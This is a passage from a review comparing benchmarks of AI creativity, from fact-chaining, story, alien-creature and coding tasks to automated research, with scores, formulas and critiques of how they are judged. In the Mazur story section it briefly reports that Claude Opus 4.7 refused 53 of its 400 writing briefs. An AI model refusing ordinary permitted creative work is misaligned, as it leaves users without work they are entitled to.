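Analogies and blends get three further scores, for the invention's originality, its coherence, and how well the model used the connection to build it. Each task's score is the unweighted average of its dimensions, three for association and six each for analogies and blends. The overall score is the average of the three task scores.

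Suppose the distances in the photosynthesis chain are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and its originality is 0.3. Its surprise is then 0.5. Since the chain passes the usefulness check, its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.60. If one of the three facts were false, the score would be 0.

The table gives the four highest overall scores out of 100, with each model's rank among the 35 in brackets.

| Model | Overall | Association | Analogy | Blending |
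|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.2 (1) | 45.4 (11) | 55.4 (6) | 64.8 (1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 (2) | 45.6 (10) | 61.1 (2) | 56.5 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 (3) | 51.4 (1) | 63.1 (1) | 41.4 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7 (4) | 39.1 (22) | 47.3 (11) | 59.5 (2) |

Of the three tasks, association and blending have the least similar scores, with a correlation of 0.54. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ranks second on blending and 22nd on association. Analogy correlates with each of them at about 0.7. The overall ranking also depends on weighting the three tasks equally.

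Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5 came 17th overall with 37.6, well behind Claude Opus 4.6 and just ahead of Meta's much older Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 36.0. More capable models still tend to score higher. In their study of word-association tests, Schapiro and colleagues found that overall KOMBINE scores correlate with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.61.

### Pass rates decide most of the ranking

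Because a failed answer scores zero on everything, the published averages for surprise and originality mostly reflect how often a model passes. Dividing them by the pass rate gives the averages for passing answers alone.

On association, pass rates range from 29.8% for GLM-4.5-Air to 77.6% for GPT-5.2. Among the chains that passed, average surprise ranges only from 0.63 to 0.71 and average originality from 0.29 to 0.39. The association ranking therefore mostly reflects how often a model's chains contain only true facts.

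Among chains that passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest originality of the 35 models, at 0.39. It ranks 22nd because only 57% of its chains passed. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks first, has a middling originality of 0.32. A researcher who wants unusual ideas and is willing to check the facts could reasonably prefer Gemini.

Pass rates also explain why the overall rankings correlated at 0.998 or higher when Schapiro and colleagues recalculated the scores with two other embedding models. This is good evidence that the choice of embedding doesn't matter for this ranking, but the ranking could hardly have moved much, because the embedding has no effect on which answers pass.

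The small number of test pairs is a bigger worry. Pass rates for analogies and blends move in steps of 3.3 points, which implies about 30 pairs per model on each task. About 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's blends passed, each adding an average of 2.6 points to its blending score. With one fewer pass, it would have fallen just behind GPT-6 Astra overall. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-6 Astra on analogy is also smaller than the points from one average analogy. Its deficit on blending is more reliable, since only about 17 of its blends passed, eight fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

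### Why models fail at blending

On average across the 35 models, 59.0% of associations, 53.4% of analogies and 43.4% of blends passed. Nearly all the difficulty of blending is in the first step, finding an abstract structure that both things share. Once a model had found one, it described a coherent new concept 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues call this difficulty with the first step the abstraction bottleneck.

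When asked to merge photosynthesis and bread, some models gave ideas that did not fit both. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. This describes bread, but photosynthesis does not make a plant's air spaces that way. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that yeast converts energy inside a porous starch structure whose gas spaces control the process, but in bread the process produces the gas spaces. Among the frontier models, only Claude Opus 4.6 passed, with the idea that an activating agent makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product.

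A shared structure can fail by being so specific that it fits only one of the two things, or by being too vague, as in "both involve change". Even the answer that passed is debatable, since "rise" suits dough better than a leaf. But at least one model found a valid structure for each pair, so none of the pairs was impossible.

The same step accounts for most of the 23.4-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 on blending. Claude's passing blends scored almost as well as GPT's, averaging 0.73 against 0.78. If Claude had passed as often as GPT and its passing blends had still averaged 0.73, it would have scored about 61 instead of 41. The difference in blend quality accounts for only about four points of the gap.

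Schapiro and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the bottleneck. One is that language models lack experience of the world. Brain-imaging studies suggest that mental imagery helps people combine concepts. The second is that a blend needs a new description that covers both things, while an analogy uses the existing structure of one thing to describe the other.

The human results fit the second explanation better. People have plenty of experience of the world, yet they also found blending the hardest task. Their pass rate fell from 32.9% on analogies to 12.8% on blends, a steeper drop than the models'. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both did better on blends than on analogies.

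### Models invent the same things

The 35 models invented 2,070 concepts in the analogy and blending tasks. To see how often the models repeated one another, Schapiro and colleagues compared the features listed for each concept. They counted two concepts for the same pair as a match if at least two features of one had close equivalents in the other.

By this measure, 19.9% of the concepts matched another model's. The rate was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for analogies. This is likely because a blend has to use both given things, so different models start from the same features, while in an analogy each model chooses what to carry across.

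For opera and documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and took their melodies from speech, so they are nearly the same idea. Other matches are looser. "Vote insurance" matched Claude Fable 5.1's "legitimacy stress test" because both protect votes and involve an election commission, but an insurance scheme and a stress test are different inventions. The 19.9% figure therefore measures overlap between descriptions and probably overstates how often models had the same idea.

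Two models from the same company gave matching answers 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% for models from different companies. The effect was strongest for DeepSeek and Anthropic, while OpenAI's models matched one another slightly less often than they matched other companies' models. A model scores lower on originality when other models from its company give similar answers, and at least ten of the 35 models are Anthropic's. This probably changes the ranking only slightly, because pass rates matter much more.

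### People on the same tasks

Schapiro and colleagues also recruited 120 people online and kept 75 after screening out those who seemed to have used AI. Each person worked on five pairs per task. People produced a factual association 22.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the models. They scored 13.7 overall, below the weakest model, Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 17.4. They beat some models on individual tasks, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on analogies.

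The result is weak evidence about creative professionals, as Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge, because the participants were ordinary online volunteers. The association task also rewards encyclopedic knowledge, and language models have far more of it than people do. Any item a participant skipped counted as zero. Human and model originality scores are not directly comparable either, because the scorer compared each answer only with others from the same group, human or model.

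People and models also drew on different material. In their associations, models more often named people and places, such as Galileo or London, and linked them with relations like "wrote" or "invented by". People more often used everyday objects, conditions and qualities, and linked them with relations like "leads to". Schapiro and colleagues suggest that people and models working together might therefore produce a wider range of ideas than either alone.

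### How reliable the judges are

In KOMBINE, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 alone checks the facts in associations and analogies. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 makes the other judgments. Anthropic and OpenAI also made the models that lead the three tasks.

The judges on the panel agree only moderately. Schapiro and colleagues measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when judges give nearly the same scores and near 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 across the five kinds of judgment. Agreement was among the highest on whether a blend's shared structure fits both things, which gives some support to the finding about the bottleneck.

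One member of the research team also rated 60 answers without knowing the panel's verdicts or which model had written each answer. The rater agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of 150 judgments. Agreement was 75% on the 96 judgments where all three judges agreed with one another, but only about 50% on the 54 where they split. Because the check relied on a single rater, who also worked on the benchmark, it cannot show whether the judges favor particular models.

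Schapiro and colleagues then recalculated the ranking using only the answers on which the panel was unanimous. The new ranking correlated with the full one at 0.945 across the 21 models compared, and at 0.79 among the top eight. The broad order therefore seems reliable, but the exact places at the top are less so.

### Totaling the chains instead of averaging them: CREATE

KOMBINE's association prompt asks for as many chains as possible, but the scorer averages over them, so a weak extra chain lowers the score. The benchmark *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, March 2026) rewards a long list instead. In one example, the model must connect the actress Dakota Johnson to people who starred in fantasy or science-fiction films. One answer is that she appeared in *Materialists* with Chris Evans, who played Captain America. Another is that her stepfather, Antonio Banderas, voiced Puss in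 Boots in *Shrek*.

Each question in CREATE has at least one valid connection by design. A program starts from two Wikidata entries with something in common, such as two actors in *Goodfellas*, and adds a fact about one of them, such as that he is also a painter. The question is then how the other actor is connected to a painter. The benchmark has about 930 such questions on people, genes and drugs.

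The scorer first discards chains that contain a false fact. Each remaining chain gets a strength from 1 to 5, depending on how exclusive its links are. Playing on the same sports team is a strong link, while attending the same university is a weak one because so many people have done it. The scorer then multiplies each chain's strength by its distance from the most similar chain already counted, so that repeats earn almost nothing. A setting called patience, p, determines how much the later chains count:

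utility = Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × strengthᵢ × distanceᵢ

The scorer puts the chains in the order that gives the highest total, and the first chain has a distance of 1. Suppose a model gives three true chains with strengths of 4, 4 and 3. The second is completely different from the first, with a distance of 1, and the third nearly repeats an earlier one, with a distance of 0.1. At a patience of 0.7, the utility is 4 + 2.8 + 0.15, or about 6.9. At a patience of 0.9, it is about 7.8.

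At a patience of 0.9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.4, GPT-5 12.0, Gemini 3 Pro 10.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 5.3. In a separate test at a patience of 1.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not differ significantly.

Five models in CREATE also have association scores in KOMBINE. The table gives their CREATE results, using medium or high reasoning effort for models that have that setting.

| Model | CREATE utility (p = 0.9) | True chains per question | KOMBINE association |
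|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7 | 4.6 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5 | 7.9 | 47.9 |

Among the five models tested on both benchmarks, GPT-5 mini has the best association score in KOMBINE and the lowest utility in CREATE, while GPT-4.1 is last in KOMBINE and second in CREATE. Both benchmarks require models to link things through chains of facts, but a researcher would reach opposite conclusions about these two models depending on which benchmark they used. Five models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the benchmarks differ in their questions, judges and scoring.

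Scores also depend on reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works before it answers. Changing it from low to high raised GPT-5 mini's score from 7.0 to 10.2, because the model found three times as many true chains. At the high setting, it would come second among the five models in the table. The same change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score only from 4.9 to 5.4.

CREATE's main score doesn't measure originality in KOMBINE's sense, because it never compares one model's chains with another's. A separate analysis of 300 questions made this comparison and found that a typical good chain was very close to one already in the pool of answers. The average distances for the four models compared were only 0.02 to 0.04. Showing GPT-5 mini its earlier answers and asking for different ones raised its average distance from 0.02 to 0.06, while just telling it to be creative made little difference.

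Breaking the judgment into narrow questions made three AI judges agree more. Their agreement on CREATE's utility scores was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 when they simply rated how creative the answers were.

Both benchmarks use AI judges that may reject true facts. On 346 facts that people had already checked, CREATE's judge caught 94% of the false ones but also rejected 23% of the true ones. Many of its errors involved obscure facts. In one case it wrongly concluded that there was no record of a musician called Rick McPhail. KOMBINE gives its own judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the same instructions, and KOMBINE's prompt encourages models to use rare facts. A model could therefore lose points for using a true fact that the judge doesn't know, so anyone running either benchmark should check a sample of the rejected chains by hand.

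## Stories, descriptions and programs under set requirements

Answers in KOMBINE and CREATE are chains of facts or short sketches of a concept. In other benchmarks, models must produce a finished work, such as a story, a description of an animal or a working program, that meets set requirements. These benchmarks differ in how they treat work that meets only some of the requirements, and this difference alone can change the models' ranking.

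### Ten required elements

Lech Mazur, who publishes a range of tests for language models, runs the Mazur story benchmark, in which models write short stories from a brief. Each brief lists ten randomly assigned elements that the story must include: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone.

*Lech Mazur Writing*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, describes the original scoring. Each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and seven AI judges scored each story on 16 questions. The questions covered the use of each of the ten elements, plus character development, plot, atmosphere, craft, originality and cohesion. Originality therefore seems to have been one of the 16 questions. A model's score was its mean rating on a scale from 0 to 10. The last leaderboard to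 use this scoring, dated August 8, 2025, covered 50 models.

In 2026 the project switched to paired comparison. AI judges now compare two stories written to the same ten elements, and a statistical model turns the winning margins into one rating per model. On a 23-entry leaderboard from the project that year, GPT-5.4 takes the first two places, at its highest and medium reasoning settings, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, fourth of 35 models on KOMBINE, is 15th. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of its 400 briefs, and its rating counts only the stories it finished, so the rating is too high for anyone who needs every brief answered.

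Epoch AI labels its copy of the data "Flawed" but gives no reason beside the label. It says it froze the data at August 2025 because the new ratings can't be converted to the old 0–10 scale and depend on which models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change while its stories stay the same. These may not be the reasons for the label.

The design also has weaknesses. Only AI models judge the stories, and requiring ten random elements leads to premises that few writers would choose. A high rank shows skill at combining elements that don't easily fit together, which may not produce stories that people enjoy reading.

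### Five sentences from three words

A much smaller story task comes from psychology. The writer gets three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and has to use them in a creative story of at most five sentences. The instructions explicitly rule out the obvious plot, in this case stamping and sending a letter.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people in the UK and 60 models to write one story for each of four word sets. The words were close in meaning in two sets and far apart in the other two, as in "organ", "empire" and "comply". The team removed stories with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, which left 431.

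A program scored the stories on several measures. For diversity, it calculated the average embedding distance between a story and all the others written from the same words. For novelty, it first calculated D, the average distance between the main words in a text:

novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

Because the novelty formula ignores the sign of the difference, a story whose words are unusually similar can score as high on novelty as one whose words are unusually far apart. The surprise measure compares D from one sentence to the next, so a story could change subject completely in every sentence and still score zero if each sentence had the same spread of words.

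People's stories were more diverse, novel and surprising than the models' stories, which were longer and more complex. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Two graduate students with creative writing experience broadly agreed with the automatic measures, but ordinary readers and AI judges rated the models' stories as more creative.

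Ismayilzada and colleagues compared the 60 models only as a group, so they did not identify a leading model. With just four stories per model, any ranking would have been mostly noise. The task is better suited to comparing groups, or to a study with many more word sets.

### From seven constraints to 39

A model might write a good story by retelling one from its training data. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) tries to make this harder by adding requirements. Many existing stories feature a dragon, fewer combine a dragon, love and the sea, and almost none would happen to meet 39 separate requirements. *CS4* argues that if a model's stories stay good as the requirements multiply, the model is composing rather than retelling.

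CS4 has 100 story ideas, each with sets of 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints, for 500 prompts in total. GPT-4 wrote the constraints. For half of the ideas, it worked backward from a human story so that at least one story could meet them all. GPT-4 also wrote a basic story for each idea without seeing the constraints. The model under test then had to revise that story to meet the constraints in about 500 words. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged whether the result met each constraint and how coherent it was.

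The quality score is a story's coherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of constraints it meets. A story with a coherence of 0.8 that meets 60% of its constraints scores 0.48. The table gives rounded scores for the constraints taken from human stories. All six models have about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

| Model | Quality with 7 constraints | Quality with 39 | Drop |
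|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| OLMo Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

OLMo Instruct leads under seven constraints but falls well behind Gemma and Mistral under 39, so testing only one level would not show the change in ranking.

The score at 39 constraints is a better guide to creativity than the size of the drop. Atmakuru and colleagues treat a smaller drop as a sign of greater creativity, but a model can also have a small drop because it starts low. OLMo Base, for example, has the second-smallest drop and the worst stories at both levels.

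The three OLMo models are one model at successive stages of training. OLMo Instruct, which had extra post-training on human preferences, is 0.16 ahead of OLMo SFT with seven constraints but only 0.04 ahead with 39. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that this training helps a model pick good stories from memory, which helps little when no remembered story fits the constraints. However, OLMo Instruct's stories also ran over the length limit, with a median of 843 words, and longer stories have more room to meet constraints.

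CS4 does not measure originality directly. Quality could also fall because 39 requirements are hard to meet at once, and the study did not test how well people would do with them.

### How compliance falls as requirements pile up

Requirements are harder to meet in combination, even when the task doesn't call for creativity. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with between one and 12 requirements. One prompt calls for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and avoids the letter "e" and any word longer than eight letters. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, check every requirement.

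When a task had only one requirement, the models met it about 72% of the time on average. Each further requirement cut the pass rate for any single one to about 92% of its previous level:

pass rate with k requirements = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

With eight requirements, this gives 41%, but the models met all eight in only 5.7% of their answers. Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each one multiply. Even a model that met each of eight requirements 90% of the time would meet all of them in only 43% of its answers (0.9⁸).

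GPT-5.5 led, meeting every requirement in 64.2% of its answers across all levels, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (49.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (39.4%). Gemini ranks third by this all-or-nothing measure but 11th by the average share of requirements met, behind two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. GPT-5.5's success rate fell below 50% at seven requirements, while 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

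Planning the answer first made no difference, and models met only one or two more requirements when they could correct themselves or take the best of five attempts. Performance fell about twice as fast on requirements about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, as on those about particular words.

Vasileva's texts are short exercises, and the scores don't measure their quality, but the results are relevant to every constrained creative task. The original Mazur score and CS4 both give partial credit, so a model that regularly misses one or two elements can still score well. If the user needs every element, the researcher should also report how often a model includes all of them.

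### The same brief all at once or bit by bit

Writers often add requirements as they go. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 160 story briefs, giving them each brief both in one message and over five to nine turns. In the multi-turn version, the models responded after each turn, and only the final story counted.

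One brief is for a story about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. In the bit-by-bit version, the model receives the requirements to use the second person and to reveal that she is an android only after it has written about her, so it has to rework the text.

AI judges scored each story for adherence, which is the share of requirements met, and rated its structure from 1 to 5. The main score combines the two:

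Creative Integrity = adherence × (structure − 1) / 4

The average fell from 0.488 with the full brief to 0.347 when the requirements came gradually. Adherence dropped from 0.85 to 0.74, and structure from 3.2 to 2.8. In the 180 pairs of stories where both versions met the same share of requirements, the stories written from the full brief still had better structure. The models could therefore keep track of the requirements and still fail to build a coherent story around them.

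The drop in scores varied widely between models. Google's Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its score, while IBM's Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under both conditions, with Gemma first and Qwen 3.5 9B second. The delivery method therefore made no difference for choosing among these models, but it would matter a lot for estimating how well any of them works as a writing partner.

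Three people who rated 50 of the pairs also preferred the structure and craft of the stories from full briefs, although their ratings varied considerably. The AI judges rated the bit-by-bit stories slightly higher on originality, while the human ratings tended to favor the stories from full briefs, but with no clear difference. The study includes no proprietary models, and the largest of these could handle bit-by-bit briefs better.

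### Creatures for other planets

The psychologist Thomas Ward found in 1994 that when people invent animals from other planets, most of the creatures have legs, a symmetrical body and other features of Earth animals. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) turned this exercise into a benchmark. Ten models described creatures under six prompts, 30 times each. The baseline prompt asks for a creature on an alien planet, and another adds that it should be as different as possible from any on Earth. Three more each set one condition on the planet, which has no light, ten times Earth's gravity or oceans of ammonia. The last asks for full detail about the creature's biology.

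Three AI judges check ten features of each creature, including how it moves, senses, reproduces and gets energy. A feature gets a point if it differs in kind from the Earth norm. Rolling gets a point, but having six legs doesn't, because the creature still walks. Features missing from the description get no points. The judges' scores agreed closely, at 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

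The table gives average scores out of ten for November 2026, overall and for three of the prompts.

| Model | Overall | Baseline | As different as possible | High gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B (open) | 6.55 | 6.88 | 8.74 | 3.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.42 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 1.24 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 5.41 | 5.16 | 9.42 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.8 (open) | 5.23 | 4.54 | 9.81 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.14 | 4.26 | 9.82 | 2.69 |
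| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 4.97 | 3.18 | 9.87 | 2.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 4.84 | 3.99 | 8.68 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.72 | 3.20 | 9.19 | 4.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 | 3.07 | 9.61 | 2.31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.28 | 2.16 | 8.82 | 0.34 |

Ministral 3 14B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, came first by more than a point. The five open-weight models averaged 5.40 and the five proprietary ones 4.58. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), though with so few models the test could have missed a real one. Without the highest and lowest scorers, Ministral 3 and GPT-6 Luna, the gap shrinks from 0.82 to about 0.20.

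Ministral 3 also loses its lead when models are told to make a creature as unlike Earth's as possible, coming ninth of ten. The open-weight and proprietary averages are almost the same, at 9.30 and 9.35. All the models can produce strange creatures when told to, so the overall ranking mostly reflects how far each one departs from familiar creatures without that instruction. This matters to a user who types a plain prompt, but it is a weaker measure of what the model can do.

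Length also affects scores, since a longer description covers more features. Ministral 3's descriptions averaged 1,916 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), about twice as many as Grok 4.7's, though Grok earned more points per token. The wording of the prompts matters even more. When Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen reworded them, model scores typically shifted by 1.21 points, more than Ministral 3's lead over Grok, and the rankings from two wordings had a median correlation of 0.75.

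All ten models beat a group of 100 online volunteers, who averaged 1.93 on the baseline prompt. But the volunteers had signed up for a five-minute task, and short descriptions lose points for every feature they leave out. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also caution that the models were probably trained on decades of science fiction, and perhaps on Ward's own examples, so a creature that seems strange may not be original.

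AlienBench's biggest omission is that it doesn't check whether the creature could live on its planet. The score counts departures from Earth animals, so a crystalline creature that eats radiation does well whether or not it makes sense under ten times Earth's gravity. Tang, Li and colleagues (*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, 2026) criticize creativity scores of this kind for failing to separate invention that the prompt permits from invention that it rules out. The main imagination scores in their benchmark, Whiteboard, credit novelty only to the extent that the answer also respects the facts and limits in the prompt.

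Tang and colleagues tested 79 models on the same 80 items and compared several kinds of imagination with several kinds of unsupported invention. Only 23 of the 189 comparisons showed a reliable link, and in 22 of those, the models that scored higher on imagination made fewer unsupported inventions. This is some evidence that a model can be imaginative without making more unsupported inventions.

### Programs with techniques forbidden

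Part of this checking is simple for code, because a program either passes or fails its tests. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeoCoder, which bans obvious solutions to make models find others. GPT-4 solves a problem from the programming contest site Codeforces. It then lists the techniques in its solution, such as a "for" loop or recursion, and the benchmark bans one of them. GPT-4 solves the problem again under the ban, and the process repeats up to five times. The models under test then get the same problems with the same lists of bans.

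NeoCoder uses 199 problems from the easiest level of the site, with 30 correct human solutions to each. An answer scores zero unless it passes every test and avoids every banned technique. If it does both, its score is the share of its techniques that appear in none of the 30 human solutions:

score = correct (0 or 1) × obeys the bans (0 or 1) × new techniques / all techniques

A correct program that meets the requirements and uses three techniques, one of which no human used, scores 1/3. The percentages below are for GPT-4, the best of the eight models.

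| Banned techniques | Passes the tests | Obeys the bans | Share of new techniques | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 75.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 33.0 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 26.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

The bans pushed GPT-4 toward less common techniques, but more of its programs failed as bans were added. With three bans, only about three of 194 programs both worked and complied, and with four bans, none of 176 did. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B scored close to GPT-4 without bans, but their scores fell to zero by the second ban. GPT-4's lead therefore comes from a handful of programs.

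GPT-4 wrote the solutions that determined the bans, detected the techniques in every answer and was also one of the models tested. The bans therefore target techniques GPT-4 tends to use, which another model might never have used. An unusual technique also raises the score even if it adds nothing to the program. Lu and colleagues warn that later models may have seen the problems in training, so a high score from a 2026 model would be hard to interpret.

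Researchers have nevertheless kept using the benchmark. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) measured creativity with NeoCoder and CS4, and Hou and colleagues included NeoCoder and the cue-word story in their comparison of 17 models. Large models that are in practice available only through a hosted service beat smaller, locally run ones by about 15% on the writing and reasoning tasks, with the widest gap in reasoning. The large models had no significant advantage on tests of divergent thinking.

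### Combining programs and avoiding the usual one

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, addressed some of NeoCoder's limits with 1,859 harder Python problems of two kinds. The 551 "Explore" problems ban techniques one after another, much as NeoCoder does, until the solver used to build them can no longer find an answer. The 1,308 "Combo" problems require code that joins different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms. GPT-4.1 built them by merging existing programs into one that worked and then writing a problem that this program solves, so every Combo problem has a solution.

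A program earns credit only if it passes the tests, and an AI judge checks that it respects the bans. Its novelty is its distance from a reference program:

novelty = (1 − embedding similarity) + (1 − share of four-character strings in common)

If the two programs have a similarity of 0.6 and share 30% of their strings, the novelty is 0.4 + 0.7, or 1.1. For Explore, the reference is a solution written without the bans. For Combo, novelty is the average distance from the programs that were mixed.

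Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in March 2026, although it solved fewer than 60% of the problems of either kind. As in KOMBINE, much of the ranking depends on pass rates. On Combo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 7B had similar novelty (1.64 and 1.56), but Flash-Lite solved 36% of the problems and Qwen 9%, so their creativity scores were 0.51 and 0.17.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models solved more problems, but their novelty stayed level or fell. Wang and colleagues call this convergence-by-scaling. Letting a model reason before answering helped on Explore but barely helped on Combo. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because Combo depends on recalling and joining knowledge, while Explore involves searching through alternatives. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

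Three experts who reviewed 300 problems found 89.1% of them valid, so about one in nine may be faulty. The main weakness in CreativeBench's design is its choice of reference. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* that it compares each answer with a single solution rather than with the range of solutions people have tried. A program can therefore differ greatly from the reference and still be ordinary.

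Bhushan and colleagues compared AI agents with people on ten machine-learning competitions, each with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions. Agents using GPT-5 or Qwen3 32B produced approaches that differed more from those solutions than medal winners' approaches did, but the agents' solutions performed worse.

### Proposing changes to a research program

In the most open-ended task, models do research. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a model repeatedly edits a program that trains a small language model. The setup keeps a change only if it improves the trained model's ability to predict text. Each of six models made 100 changes in a row.

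Value is the share of changes that the program kept. Breadth is the share that altered a setting, or a combination of settings, that the model had not altered before. Changing the learning rate for the first time counts toward breadth, but trying a second value for it doesn't.

| Model | Value | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.42 |
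| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first for value and last for breadth, and Kimi K3 the reverse. But the spread in value is six changes out of 100, which could easily be luck, while the spread in breadth is over four times as large. GPT-5.5 altered the same settings as in the previous step 64 times, at one point 13 times in a row. DeepSeek V4 Pro also had low breadth, but because it kept switching back to settings it had tried earlier.

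Breadth seems to matter more for results than value does. Its correlation with the final improvement was 0.79, compared with −0.63 for value. Changes to new settings made up 37% of the total but produced 63% of the improvement. Value counts a tiny gain the same as a large one, so a model can score well on value by fine-tuning one setting over and over.

With only six models, neither correlation is statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues also used only one research task, and their study does not show that making a model explore more widely would improve its results. Breadth can be compared only between runs of the same length, because fewer settings remain untouched as a run goes on.

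### Choosing a task

The leaders in this table are specific to the models and dates tested.

| Task | What earns a high score | What the score misses | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur stories | Fitting ten elements into a story that AI judges prefer | Whether people enjoy the story | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
| Cue-word stories | Wording and content unlike other stories from the same words | Differences between individual models | No ranking |
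| CS4 | Staying coherent while meeting up to 39 constraints | Originality | Gemma 7B at 39 constraints (2024) |
| Many requirements at once | Meeting every rule exactly | Quality and originality | GPT-5.5 (August 2026) |
| Bit-by-bit briefs | Revising a story without losing its structure | Originality | Gemma 4 12B (September 2026) |
| AlienBench | Full descriptions with few features of Earth animals | Whether the creature suits its planet | Ministral 3 14B (November 2026) |
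| NeoCoder | Correct code with techniques that no sampled human used | Whether the new technique is any use | GPT-4 (2024) |
| CreativeBench | Correct code unlike a reference program | Whether the approach is new to people | Gemini 3 Pro (March 2026) |
| Research changes: value | Frequent improvements, however small | Size of the gains | GPT-5.5 (September 2026) |
| Research changes: breadth | Trying settings not yet altered | Whether the changes work | Kimi K3 (September 2026) |

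## Scoring the answers

An answer can meet the requirements without being original or good, so researchers score those qualities with formulas, AI judges or human professionals. The choice of method can change which model ranks first.

Scoring an answer with a formula costs almost nothing. An AI judge needs at least one model call per answer, and Beaty and colleagues collected more than 180,000 AI ratings for their benchmark. Professional readers cost far more. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, paid professional writers about $100 to mark up ten passages of roughly 400 words, which took two to three hours, and had three writers read each passage. At that rate, 50 stories of that length from each of 20 models would cost about $30,000 and take around 750 hours to read.

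### Phrases already on the web

The Creativity Index measures how much of a text a person could assemble from phrases that already exist on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. It starts from L-uniqueness, which is the share of a text's words that do not belong to any phrase of L or more words found in a large reference collection. The index adds up these shares over a range of phrase lengths:

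Creativity Index = Σ uniqueness(L), summed over L = a to b

Some researchers report the average over the range instead of the total.

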